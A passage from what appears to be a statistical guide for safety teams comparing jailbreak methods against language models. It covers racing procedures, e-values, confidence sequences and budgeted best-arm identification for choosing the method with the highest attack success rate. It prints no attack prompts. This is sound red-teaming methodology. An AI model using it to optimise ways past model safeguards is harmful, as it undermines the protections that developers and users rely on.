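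The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever value gives the answer it wants. A margin also means little if the judge's errors alone could produce a larger lead.

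## Can weak methods be dropped early without losing the error guarantee?

A team with eight methods and 500 requests needs 4,000 results to fill in its outcome table. If one method has failed on nearly all of its first 50 requests and another has succeeded on most of them, testing the weak one on the remaining 450 seems wasteful. Racing procedures avoid this by testing all the methods in parallel and dropping a method once the data show it is unlikely to be the best. But this requires the team to look at the data many times, and the tests and intervals described so far allow for only one look.

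### What repeated looks do

Suppose T and C are equally good. The team tests the difference at the 0.05 level after every 50 requests, up to 500, and announces a winner as soon as p falls to 0.05 or below. Each look has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one in ten looks is about 19%. (It would be 40% if the looks were independent. Each look reuses the earlier data, so the false positives tend to coincide.)

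More looks make false positives more likely. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of runs. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false positive is eventually certain if there is no limit on the number of looks.

Confidence intervals fail for the same reason. A 95% interval misses the true difference in 5% of studies when the number of requests is fixed in advance. This team stops when the interval excludes zero, and if the methods are equal, every interval that excludes zero is wrong.

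Clinical trials have long dealt with this by scheduling the looks and using a stricter threshold at each one. With ten equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.0106 per look keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. This covers only a single comparison, so a race among eight methods also has to correct for the number of methods.

### A Hoeffding race

Maron and Moore introduced the basic procedure in *Hoeffding Races*, where they raced prediction models to find the one with the lowest error. The same steps work for finding the method with the highest ASR.

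The race relies on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with true average α and observed average p̂,

$$P(|\hat p-\alpha|>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for every n and every α, with no bell-curve approximation. Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability δ and solving for ε gives an interval p̂ ± ε that misses with probability at most δ:

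$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

That covers one method at one look. With m methods and L looks, the race computes mL intervals, and any of them could miss. The probability that at least one does is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, mLδ. To keep the total error at Δ, the team therefore sets δ = Δ/(mL), which makes the half-width after n requests

$$\varepsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mL/\Delta)}{2n}}.$$

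The race then runs as follows.

1. Put the requests in random order.
2. Run every surviving method on the next block of requests.
3. Compute each survivor's interval, p̂ ± ε(n).
4. Find the highest lower limit, and drop every method whose upper limit is below it.
5. Repeat until one method is left, the requests run out, or ε(n) is small enough for the team's purposes.

The rule guarantees that the best method survives with probability at least 1 − Δ. Suppose all the intervals contain their true rates. The best method's upper limit is then at least its true rate, which is at least any rival's true rate, which is at least that rival's lower limit. The best method's upper limit therefore never falls below a rival's lower limit, so the rule cannot drop it.

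The guarantee does not ensure a single winner. If several methods survive to the end, the data are not sufficient to distinguish between them. The guarantee also does not apply to the leader's observed ASR, which is probably higher than its true ASR.

Maron and Moore define a model's "true" error as its average error over all the available test points. For jailbreak methods, the corresponding guarantee is about which method would have done best on the whole test set. The guarantee extends to a wider population of requests only if the test set is a random sample from that population.

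### Eight methods and ten looks

Dividing a total error probability of 5% equally among eight methods and ten looks (one every 50 requests) gives each interval an error probability of 0.05/80, or 0.000625. When all the intervals have the same half-width, the race drops a method once it trails the leader by more than two half-widths.

| Requests so far | Half-width | Observed gap needed to drop a method |
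|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 57 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 40 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 18 points |

An observed gap of 58 points is enough to drop the weaker method at the first look, and a gap of 30 points is enough at 200 requests. A 10-point gap would need about 1,600 requests if the team spread its ten looks over that range, or about 1,900 if it kept looking every 50 requests, because of the extra looks.

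In the eight-method comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, each method faced 50 requests per target model, and the best score on one target was 50%. On that target, 50 requests would have been too few for a Hoeffding race to drop even a method that failed every time.

The race can still save a lot of work when the methods differ widely. Suppose the observed rates stay close to 80%, 75%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The three weakest methods drop out after 50 requests, and the next three drop out one at a time, after 100, 150 and 200. The top two run to the end, and the race still can't tell which is better. It uses 1,600 results instead of 4,000.

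Maron and Moore also found that the savings from racing depend on how spread out the candidates are. On a robot-juggling problem, the race cut 95 models to six using 15,637 model tests, compared with 92,340 for exhaustive testing. On a pool-table problem, 75 of the 95 models survived, and the race saved only about a tenth of the work. On all six of their problems, the survivors included the model that exhaustive testing would have chosen.

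They also call their own bound "extremely pessimistic". It adds up the error probabilities as if misses never coincided, but an interval that misses after 200 requests has probably missed after 150 as well. Extra looks widen the intervals only slightly, because the number of looks, L, appears inside a logarithm. Looking after every request instead of every 50 raises the half-width at 500 requests from 9 points to 11.

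A later paper, Maron and Moore's *The Racing Algorithm*, tightens the intervals without extra data. If all the intervals are valid at once, a method's true rate lies in the overlap of all its intervals so far. Its upper limit can therefore be set to the lowest upper limit computed so far, and its lower limit to the highest lower limit.

### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals wide enough for the worst case, which for 0/1 outcomes is a true rate of 50%. A method that succeeds 2% of the time has much less random variation, but its interval is just as wide.

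Empirical Bernstein bounds address this by estimating the variance from the data. In a widely used version by Maurer and Pontil, from 2009, the half-width is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(4/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V̂ is the sample variance. The first term shrinks when the outcomes vary little. The second is the price of not knowing the variance in advance, and it fades quickly as n grows.

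On jailbreak test sets, the empirical Bernstein interval is often no narrower than the Hoeffding interval. In the eight-method race, the two are about equally wide after 200 requests for a method with an ASR of 2%. After 500 requests, the empirical Bernstein half-width for that method is 6.7 points, compared with 9.0 for Hoeffding. For a method with an ASR of 50%, the empirical Bernstein interval is wider at both sample sizes, with a half-width of 13.5 points against 9.0 after 500 requests.

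Since each outcome is zero or one, the team can instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval with the same error probability of 0.000625. This interval is never wider than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact binomial probabilities, which Hoeffding's inequality only bounds. It keeps the guarantee when the requests are independent draws from a population. If a method has succeeded on 4 of 200 requests, its upper limit is about 8%, compared with 16% from Hoeffding. A leader with 40 successes has a lower limit of about 11%, which is above 8%, so the team can already drop the weak method at a gap of 18 points.

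### Racing on paired differences

All these races give each method its own interval, which loses the advantage of running every method on the same requests. *The Racing Algorithm* therefore also describes races that use the difference between two candidates at each test point. In Maron and Moore's extreme example, the two models are identical. Their separate intervals would overlap for a very long time, but their difference is zero at every test point, so the race can soon treat them as equivalent and drop one.

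A paired race splits the error budget differently. The best of eight methods has seven rivals, so over ten looks there are 70 occasions on which a rival could wrongly eliminate it. If the chance of a mistake on each occasion is at most 0.05/70, or about 0.0007, the best method stays in the race with probability at least 95%. This argument works even if the team doesn't know which method is best.

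Pairing helps much only if the test uses it. Suppose T alone succeeds on 12% of requests and C alone on 2%, as in the earlier example with 14% disagreement. The table shows roughly how many requests are needed to drop C at this steady 10-point lead.

| Rule | Requests |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, separate rates | 1,600 |
| Hoeffding, paired differences | 1,450 |
| Empirical Bernstein, paired differences | 770 |
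| McNemar's exact test, one-sided | 160 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the differences, which runs from −1 to +1, so it gains almost nothing when most of them are zero. The empirical Bernstein bound responds to the low variance. McNemar's exact test does far better than either because it ignores the ties and uses exact coin-toss probabilities for the rest. With a look every 50 requests, the team would drop C at 200. At 150 the split would be 18 to 3, with a one-sided p-value of 0.00075, just above the threshold.

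The 1,600-request requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from racing itself. Exact paired tests are a better choice for racing with 0/1 outcomes. If the methods disagree on 30% of requests, these tests need about 350 requests to detect the same lead, which the larger test sets can still provide.

Maron and Moore made racing faster by assuming that each model's errors follow a bell curve. Their Bayesian races drop a model when its probability of being better than some rival falls below a threshold. On a protein-structure problem, exhaustive testing took 471,675 tests, the Hoeffding race 349,405, the Bayesian race about 204,000, and the Bayesian race on paired differences about 4,400. The paired race chose a model that was worse than the best one by 0.05 standard deviations of the quantity being predicted.

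Bayesian races have no proof of correctness and sometimes discard good models early, especially when the errors aren't normally distributed. Jailbreak outcomes fit a normal distribution badly at the start of a race. A method that fails on its first five requests has a sample variance of zero, so the calculation treats its success rate as known exactly.

### F-Race and irace

Researchers who tune optimization software similarly use a set of practice problems to choose among hundreds of possible settings. Their best-known racing procedure is F-Race, which Birattari, Stützle and colleagues introduced in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics*.

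F-Race ranks the candidates within each problem, so a hard problem can't drown out the differences between them. Applied to jailbreak methods, it would rank the methods within each request. If three of eight methods succeed on a request, they share the average of ranks 1 to 3, which is 2, and the five failures share the average of ranks 4 to 8, which is 6. Let $R_{lj}$ be method j's rank on request l, and $R_j$ the sum of its ranks over k requests. With m methods still in the race, the Friedman test computes

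$$F=\frac{(m-1)\sum_{j}\left(R_j-\frac{k(m+1)}{2}\right)^2}{\sum_{l}\sum_{j}R_{lj}^2-\frac{km(m+1)^2}{4}}.$$

The numerator is large when some methods consistently rank better than others. If F exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, F-Race compares the best-ranked method with each of the others and drops those that are significantly worse. Then it moves on to the next problem and tests again.

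Birattari and colleagues tried this on 256 configurations of an algorithm for finding short routes between cities. They simulated 1,000 races, each with a budget of 1,280 runs, and compared F-Race with two races based on paired t-tests. On average, F-Race ended with 8 candidates, each tested on about 78 problems, while the t-test race with no correction for multiple tests ended with 31, each tested on 18. The t-test race with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate among the tests, dropped only two or three candidates on average.

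F-Race's winners did significantly better on new problems than those of either rival method. They did not differ significantly from the winners of an exhaustive search that used about 15 times as many runs.

The speed comes partly from a weaker error guarantee. F-Race tests at an approximate 5% level at every step, and the paper describes no correction for the number of steps, so the problem of repeated looks still applies in full. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with few 0/1 outcomes. When two methods are left, F simplifies to (b − c)²/(b + c), the approximate version of McNemar's test. A split of 4 to 0 gives F = 4, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84, even though two equally good methods would split four disagreements this unevenly one time in eight.

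The irace software extends F-Race to settings where the candidates are not all listed in advance. In each iteration it generates new configurations and races them (Pérez Cáceres, López-Ibáñez and Stützle, 2014), and it favours new candidates that resemble the best ones so far. In *The irace package*, López-Ibáñez, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues (2016) added an "elitist" form of racing, which ensures that the configurations it returns are the ones tested on the most problems.

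F-Race and irace are useful heuristics for finding a good candidate quickly, which may be enough for a safety team that only wants a strong method for internal testing. Neither controls the probability of dropping the best method, so a paper shouldn't present the surviving method as proven to be the best. Successive halving, which drops a fixed share of the candidates at each stage, doesn't test for significance.

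### Betting against the null hypothesis

The races described so far that have an error guarantee all need a fixed number of looks, because they divide the allowed error among the looks. A team that planned ten looks and reaches the tenth without a result has used all of its allowed error and cannot add an eleventh. E-values let a team keep the guarantee without fixing the number of looks.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money a gambler holds after starting with £1 and betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that T is no better than C. Each time exactly one method succeeds on a request, the gambler stakes half of their current money on it being T. Their money is multiplied by 1.5 if T succeeded and by 0.5 if C did.

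When the methods are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss, and the average factor is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. If C is better, the average factor is below 1. So under the null hypothesis the gambler cannot expect to make money. After b disagreements in T's favour and c in C's, the gambler has

$$W=1.5^{\,b}\times 0.5^{\,c}.$$

Each factor is an e-value, and so is the running product. A large product is evidence against the null hypothesis because it would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true.

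By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that W *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why when α = 0.05, suppose a gambler starts with £1, can't borrow, and stops on reaching £20. Stopping early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final amount is at most £1. If the gambler reached £20 more than one time in twenty, the average would be more than £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the gambler checks the total.

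An e-process is a sequence whose average is at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop. With an e-process, the team can check the results after every request, stop at any time, or continue past the planned end if the result is unclear.

The 12-to-2 split from the earlier example gives W = 1.5^12 × 0.5^2, or about 32, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The 20-to-10 split gives only 3.2.

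The size of the bet affects how quickly the test reaches a result. Staking half the money on each disagreement amounts to comparing a coin that favours T 75% of the time with a fair one. If T wins 12 of every 14 disagreements, and the methods disagree on 14% of requests, the gambler reaches £20 after about 90 requests on average. A single test at a fixed sample size needs about 115 requests for 80% power. If T wins only two-thirds of the disagreements, half the money is too large a stake, and a third would work better. The team may change the stake during the study based on earlier results, but choosing it after seeing the result it applies to would break the guarantee.

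To race eight methods, the team runs a separate bet for every method against every other and drops a method when W for any rival's bet against it reaches 7/0.05 = 140. The best method has seven rivals, and each rival's bet has at most a 0.05/7 chance of ever reaching 140, so the best method survives with probability at least 95%, however many times the team looks at the results. The split of 18 to 3 after 150 requests just missed the threshold in the ten-look McNemar race, but here it gives W = 185, so the team drops C.

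The flexibility of e-values generally comes with some loss of power. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, their e-value procedure produced false positives in 2.2% of studies, so it was stricter than the 5% limit required. If a team knows that it will look only once, an ordinary test at a fixed sample size usually has more power. E-values also help to control the false discovery rate when many comparisons arrive over time.

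### Confidence sequences

The same betting argument produces intervals. For every candidate value of a method's true ASR, say 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, imagine a gambler who bets against that value. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. So if the team keeps only the values whose gamblers are still below £20, the true value stays in the set for the whole study with probability at least 95%. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

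$$P(\alpha\in C_n \text{ for every } n)\ge 0.95.$$

A simple version for 0/1 outcomes keeps every rate at which the Beta posterior from the section on single success rates has a density above 0.05. After 32 successes in 50 requests, this gives an interval from 42% to 82%, while the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 50% to 76%. The first interval is 14 points wider because it must remain valid no matter when the results are checked.

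A confidence sequence for the paired difference is often the most useful quantity to monitor. The team can stop when the whole interval lies above the margin it has set, so one procedure shows whether T is better and whether the lead is large enough to matter. The team can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow.

### Sequential evaluation in 2026

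Several papers from 2026 apply these tools to AI evaluation. They differ mainly in what they let the tester choose along the way.

In Zhou and colleagues' audits, the auditor also uses the results so far to choose which kinds of case to examine. The null hypothesis is that the model meets a minimum standard on every subgroup above a certain size. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup where the model looks weak, draws a random case from it, and multiplies the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is below the standard, divided by its probability if the model is exactly at it.

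Suppose the standard is 90% safe responses and the auditor bets on 70%. Each unsafe response multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each safe one by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Six unsafe responses in 20 bring the evidence to about 22, enough to reject the claim that the model meets the standard everywhere. Zhou and colleagues report that their procedures sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations and do better than audits with a fixed plan.

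An audit like this can show that a weakness exists, but it cannot estimate an average success rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for bad cases, so it cannot replace a race between methods. The value of a pass also depends on the auditor's skill. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the testing budget grows, passing shows that the model is robust everywhere, provided the auditor's strategy is sure to find a weakness when there is one. They warn against drawing that conclusion when the auditor is weak.

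Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, still estimate the average over a fixed set of questions but let the tester choose the order. Their procedure uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's result on each question. It then favours questions likely to provide evidence against the two ends of the current interval, to shrink the interval as fast as possible. The confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions are wrong, because the calculation corrects for each question's probability of being picked.

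The savings are inconsistent. On some of the data sets tested, picking questions uniformly at random narrowed the interval faster than the more elaborate rules did. Wrong predictions slow the narrowing, as does giving some questions a very small chance of selection, because that forces smaller bets. A team comparing jailbreak methods usually has fewer past results to learn from than are available for a public benchmark, so a uniformly random order is a sensible default.

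Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, considers test sets divided into groups, such as languages or categories of harm. A team that wants only an overall comparison can draw requests from the groups in the proportions it cares about and monitor one confidence sequence of paired differences. If it also wants valid intervals for every group at every look and builds the overall comparison from them, the overall interval is at least √J times as wide for J equally important groups, according to Hait's simplified calculation. Settling the same overall gap then takes roughly J times as many evaluations or more. A team should therefore decide before the race whether it needs a guarantee for every group or only for the overall comparison, since this choice matters more than any refinement of the betting.

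### What has to stay fixed

All these guarantees depend on the early requests being representative of the later ones. The simplest way to ensure this is to shuffle the requests before the race and run every method on them in the same order.

Suppose nobody shuffles the test set, and its first 100 requests are about fraud. T succeeds on 20% of those and 90% of the other 400, for an overall ASR of 76%. C succeeds on 80% of the fraud requests and 50% of the rest, for 56% overall. After 50 requests T trails by 60 points, and even the very cautious Hoeffding race drops it, although its overall ASR is 20 points higher than C's.

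The target model, the judge and the number of attempts per request also have to stay the same throughout the race. If a provider updates the target model halfway through, the methods already dropped were eliminated on the old version, and the race doesn't retest them on the new one. A team that tests through a commercial service should use fixed versions of the target and judge where they are available, and restart the race if either model or the number of attempts changes.

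The attack method itself is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because some methods may store the prompts that worked on earlier requests and reuse them on later ones. The success probability of such a method rises during the race, so there is no single α for the intervals to contain. Hait states that paired comparisons must assume that, within each group of requests, the expected difference between the two systems stays the same whatever has happened before.

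Suppose a learning method succeeds on 20% of its first 100 requests and 80% of the next 400, while its rival succeeds on 65% throughout. The learner would win over all 500 requests, by 68% to 65%, and would lead by 15 points on the last 400. But after 100 requests it trails by about 45 points, so the Hoeffding race will probably drop it. Shuffling the requests doesn't help, because the method improves as it runs, whatever their order.

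In this situation, the null hypothesis of a betting test becomes that T had no advantage on any request, given everything the methods had learned by then. If the money reaches £20, the team can reject that hypothesis and conclude that T had an advantage on at least one request. It can't conclude that T has an advantage now, or that T would have the higher average over the whole test set.

A method can learn within a single request without breaking the error guarantee. If it makes 50 attempts at one request, adapts after each failure and then starts afresh on the next request, each request still gives one outcome, and the outcomes are independent. If a method learns from one request to the next, the team can train it on a separate set of requests, freeze it, and enter the frozen version in the race. The result then applies to the frozen version after that amount of training. If the team wants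 to compare the learning itself, each data point is a complete run from a fresh start, and a race needs many such runs for each method.

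## How should a fixed number of queries be divided among candidate methods?

The races in the previous section run until the data separate the methods, however long that takes. A team with a fixed number of queries instead wants to make the best choice it can with them. Suppose it has eight candidate methods and 2,400 queries, each of which is one scored attempt at one request. Giving each method 300 queries would spend as many on a method that almost never works as on each of the two leaders, even if the order of the leaders is the only thing in doubt.

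### Best-arm identification

Mathematicians study this as a problem about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The machines pay out at different unknown rates, and a player has to find the one with the highest average payout by pulling their arms. This task is called best-arm identification. Here each arm is a jailbreak method, each pull is a query and each payout is a success.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two forms of the problem. In the fixed-confidence form, the team chooses how sure it wants to be, say 95%, and tries to reach that confidence with as few queries as possible. Races with confidence bounds take this form. In the fixed-budget form, the team chooses the number of queries and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong choice.

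A fixed-budget rule selects a winner when the queries run out, even if all eight methods are identical. Being selected is therefore no evidence that a method is better than the runner-up.

The probability of a wrong choice also counts choosing a method one point below the best as just as bad as choosing one 50 points below. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) instead uses simple regret, the gap between the true rates of the best method and the chosen one. Simple regret is more useful to a safety team that wants a strong method but doesn't need the very best one.

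### How hard is the choice?

Telling two averages apart takes a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between them. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, generalised this to many candidates. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best method's true rate and method i's, the difficulty of the choice is

$$H=\sum_{i\neq\text{best}}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

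The eight methods in the racing example have true rates of 80%, 75%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The runner-up trails by 5 points and contributes 1/0.05², or 400, to H. The third method trails by 30 points and contributes only 11. H totals 428, so the runner-up accounts for nearly all the difficulty. If the runner-up's rate were 70% instead of 75%, H would fall to 128. If all seven rivals trailed by 5 points, H would be 2,800.

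The number of queries needed is a multiple of H, and the multiple grows with the certainty the team wants.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi et al., 2024) reports H for six real comparisons. H was 966 for 154 language models on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Removing the clear winner, GPT-4 Turbo, raised H to 4,462 because the remaining leaders were closer together. H was 107,445 for 205 prompts given to a single small model on school maths problems. Comparing variants of one jailbreak method is probably more like comparing those prompts than comparing those models, so choosing among variants is likely to be much harder than choosing among unrelated methods.

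### Successive rejects and successive halving

Two simple rules move queries from the weak methods to the strong ones without any confidence intervals. Successive halving splits the budget equally among rounds. In each round it gives every surviving method the same number of new queries, then drops the worse half. With m methods and B queries there are $\log_2 m$ rounds (rounded up), so each survivor gets

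$$\frac{B}{(\text{number of survivors})\times\log_2 m}$$

new queries per round. Eight methods and 2,400 queries make three rounds of 800.

| Round | Methods left | New queries for each | Total so far for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 700 |

Each finalist gets 700 queries instead of the 300 it would get under equal division. In the example, the finalists are the 80% and 75% methods. If every query uses a new request and the methods succeed independently, equal division puts those two in the wrong order about 7% of the time, while halving does so about 1% of the time with the same total number of queries. The other six methods are too far behind to affect either figure much.

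Successive rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, drops one method at a time. By the end of phase k, every method still in the contest has had a total of

$$n_k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\frac12+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\frac1i}\cdot\frac{B-m}{m+1-k}\right\rceil$$

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. In this example the totals are 135, 155, 180, 216, 270, 360 and 540. The first method to leave has had 135 queries and the two finalists have had 540 each. Successive rejects is therefore more cautious than halving at the start and less precise at the end.

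The rules also differ in how often the scores must be read. For eight candidates, Jamieson and Talwalkar count 17 score readings with halving and 36 with successive rejects. This matters to them because their candidates are partly trained models, and scoring one can take far more computation than training it a little further. A jailbreak comparison needs a label for every response whichever rule it uses, but halving lets people label the responses in three large batches, which is easier to organise than seven small ones.

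### When an early round discards the best method

Methods dropped during halving cannot return, so the first round must be informative enough to keep the best one. In the example it is, because the best method would be dropped only if four rivals outperformed it after 100 queries, and only one rival performs nearly as well.

The first round is much less reliable on a well-defended target model. Suppose the best method succeeds on 4% of requests and the other seven on 2%. After 100 queries each, the best method has four successes on average and each rival has two, but counts this small vary a lot. If the team breaks ties at random, the first round discards the best method about 15% of the time. Equal division, with 300 queries each, picks a wrong method about 26% of the time, so the budget is too small for either approach to find the best method reliably.

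Successive rejects is less likely to drop the best method early. Its first phase removes only the lowest-scoring of the eight methods, and the best method finishes last only about 1% of the time. The best method can still be dropped in a later phase, but by then it has had more queries. Another remedy is to adjust the halving schedule, for instance by dropping only two methods after the first round.

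Halving, like racing, can drop a method that improves as it runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar showed that if each candidate's score eventually settles, halving finds the best candidate given a large enough budget. The budget needed depends on how fast the scores settle, which nobody knows in advance. A method that improves slowly may overtake the leader later, so no amount of data can rule it out or confirm the leader as the best.

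### Why maximising successes is a different goal

Much of the research on bandits is about maximizing total reward during the experiment, which is a different goal from comparing methods. A team may still want to use rules designed for that goal because they are popular and easy to run.

One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives the next query to the method with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

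where $\hat p_i$ is the method's observed rate, $n_i$ is the number of queries it has had, t is the total so far and c is a constant. The second term is large for methods with few queries, so the rule occasionally returns to them. Thompson sampling keeps a Beta posterior for each method, draws one random value from each posterior and gives the next query to the method with the highest draw.

Both rules send more and more queries to the apparent leader. That suits a player collecting payouts, but a comparison needs good estimates of both the leader and its closest rival. Suppose such a rule has given 2,200 queries to the 80% method and 100 to the 75% method. The standard error of the lead is then 4.4 percentage points, almost entirely because the runner-up has received only 100 queries. Giving each method 700 queries would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points and use 900 fewer queries in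 total.

Audibert and colleagues proposed a variant, UCB-E, that explores much more. It replaces the second term with $\sqrt{a/n_i}$ and, at the end, chooses the method with the highest observed rate. They acknowledge that the right value of $a$ depends on the difficulty H, which the team can't observe. Successive rejects has no such setting.

With the right a, UCB-E has a proven guarantee. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues state it for m methods and B queries:

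$$P(\text{correct choice})\ge 1-2Bm\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{B-m}{18H}\right).$$

The chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows relative to H, but the constants are far too cautious for planning. With H = 428 and 2,400 queries, the right-hand side is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The right-hand side reaches 95% only at about 135,000 queries, although an ordinary calculation shows that halving already does well with 2,400.

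### Evidence from language models

Researchers first tried these rules on language models to choose prompts for ordinary tasks. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) repeatedly generated many candidate prompts and kept the most promising. They compared five ways of dividing the evaluations on two tasks, detecting fake news and recognising jailbreak attempts in users' messages. Equal division did worst in all four comparisons. With 50 evaluations per prompt, its final score for recognising jailbreaks was 0.77, while the other four rules scored between 0.80 and 0.85.

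UCB and UCB-E generally did better than successive rejects and halving, contrary to what Pryzant and colleagues had expected. This is only weak evidence against preferring the elimination rules, because the scores are averages of three trials on 150 test examples and many of the differences are only a few hundredths. The task was also to keep several good prompts for the next round of search, which is easier than identifying the single best one. And the UCB runs used a fairly high exploration constant, which makes the rule spread its queries more widely.

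Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the fixed-budget rules more directly in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Their framework, TRIPLE, picks one prompt from a fixed pool using either successive halving or a rule that can drop a prompt after any evaluation. With 30 prompts and 150 evaluations, the prompts that halving chose for GPT-3.5 were 15% more accurate than those chosen by equal division and 5% more than those chosen by UCB. These are relative improvements, averaged over 12 tasks that they selected for being neither too easy nor too hard.

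The advantage disappeared as the budget grew. At 30 evaluations per prompt, all the rules did about equally well, because even an equal split could find the best prompt. Careful allocation therefore matters most when the query budget is small. A team that has enough queries to run every method on a large test set may as well do so, since it also gets good estimates for the methods it rejects.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues saved more queries by predicting results instead of collecting them. They arranged the scores in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each question, and left most of it empty. They filled the gaps with low-rank factorisation, which in its simplest form predicts each score as the product of one number for the candidate and one for the question. If the table has this structure, a few scores in each row and column are enough to estimate those numbers. For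 each new query, they chose the candidate with the highest upper bound, then the question on which that candidate's predicted score was most uncertain.

Two rules, plain UCB-E and UCB-E with predictions, found a top candidate with 5% to 15% of the usual evaluations. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, they needed about 8% of the evaluations, while rules that chose at random needed 80% to 90%. Predictions helped on the hard comparisons and slightly hurt on the easy ones. These results count a choice as correct if it falls within a small margin of the best candidate, or if McNemar's test can't distinguish the two. That is a reasonable standard for choosing a method, but it doesn't show that the chosen method is the best.

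The predictions can also be wrong in a way that favours one candidate. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this with a procedure called PULSE. Suppose a candidate has already faced some of the n questions in a benchmark, and a set U of questions remains. PULSE draws one of them, question j, at random and estimates the candidate's rate as

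$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{\text{seen}}S+\lambda\sum_{U}\hat S+|U|\,(S_j-\lambda\hat S_j)\Big],$$

where S is a true score, Ŝ a predicted one and |U| the number of questions in U. The last term corrects the predictions, much as human labels correct the judge in prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a candidate has succeeded on 12 of 20 questions, and the factorisation predicts 40 successes on the remaining 80. The uncorrected estimate of its success rate is (12 + 40)/100 = 52%. If the candidate would succeed on 48 of the 80, the predictions are too low by an average of 0.1 per question. With λ = 1, the correction term then averages 80 × 0.1 = 8, and the estimate averages (12 + 40 + 8)/100 = 60%, the true rate. A single draw gives a very noisy correction, so PULSE averages the estimates from many steps. It chooses λ from earlier data and lowers it when the predictions are poor. With the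 ideal λ and a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and true scores, the variance falls by at least 36%.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on two benchmarks with 12,000 and 9,500 questions, using recorded scores for about 2,200 models on each. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. A version without the correction, which treated the predictions as true scores, did worse than one that used no predictions.

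PULSE also has a proven lower bound on its probability of choosing the best model, which holds for any finite budget that meets the theorem's conditions. With the exploration setting used in the experiments, that bound is below zero, so the evidence that PULSE works at realistic budgets comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

Those experiments were much bigger than a typical jailbreak comparison. PULSE learned about each question from the scores of thousands of older models, and it ran 64 questions at a time. On a test set of 100 requests, one batch of 64 per method would cover most of the set, leaving few results to predict. A team with eight methods and no archive of past results will probably gain more from halving.

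*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies adaptive allocation in red teaming, but its goal is to find successes within a limited budget rather than to establish which method is best.

### Small test sets

The 1% error rate calculated for halving assumes that each finalist is tested on 700 different requests. Many jailbreak test sets have only 100, so each finalist would attempt every request seven times. As when estimating a single success rate, these repeats do not reduce the part of the variance that comes from the choice of requests.

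Suppose the true lead averages 5 points but varies between requests with a variance of 0.08, and the single-attempt variances of the two methods add up to 0.20. With n requests and r attempts at each, the variance of the observed lead is (0.08 + 0.20/r)/n. The table shows how often the two leading methods are ranked in the wrong order when both are tested on the same requests.

| Requests | Equal division (300 queries each) | Halving (700 queries each) |
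|---|---|---|
| A new request for every query | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100 requests, repeated | 10% | 6% |

Halving cuts the error rate to about an eighth with new requests. With only 100 requests, it cuts the error rate by less than half, and further attempts can't bring the rate below about 4%. At that point the team should spend money on writing more requests instead of more queries.

If the claim is only about these 100 requests, the 0.08 drops out and extra attempts count in full, so the team should choose its estimand before dividing the budget.

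The rule should also keep the comparison paired. Halving and successive rejects make this easy, because all the remaining methods can be tested on the same requests in each round. UCB rules give the methods different numbers of queries, so the leading method is tested on many requests that the others are not, and those results can't be paired.

### Methods with different costs

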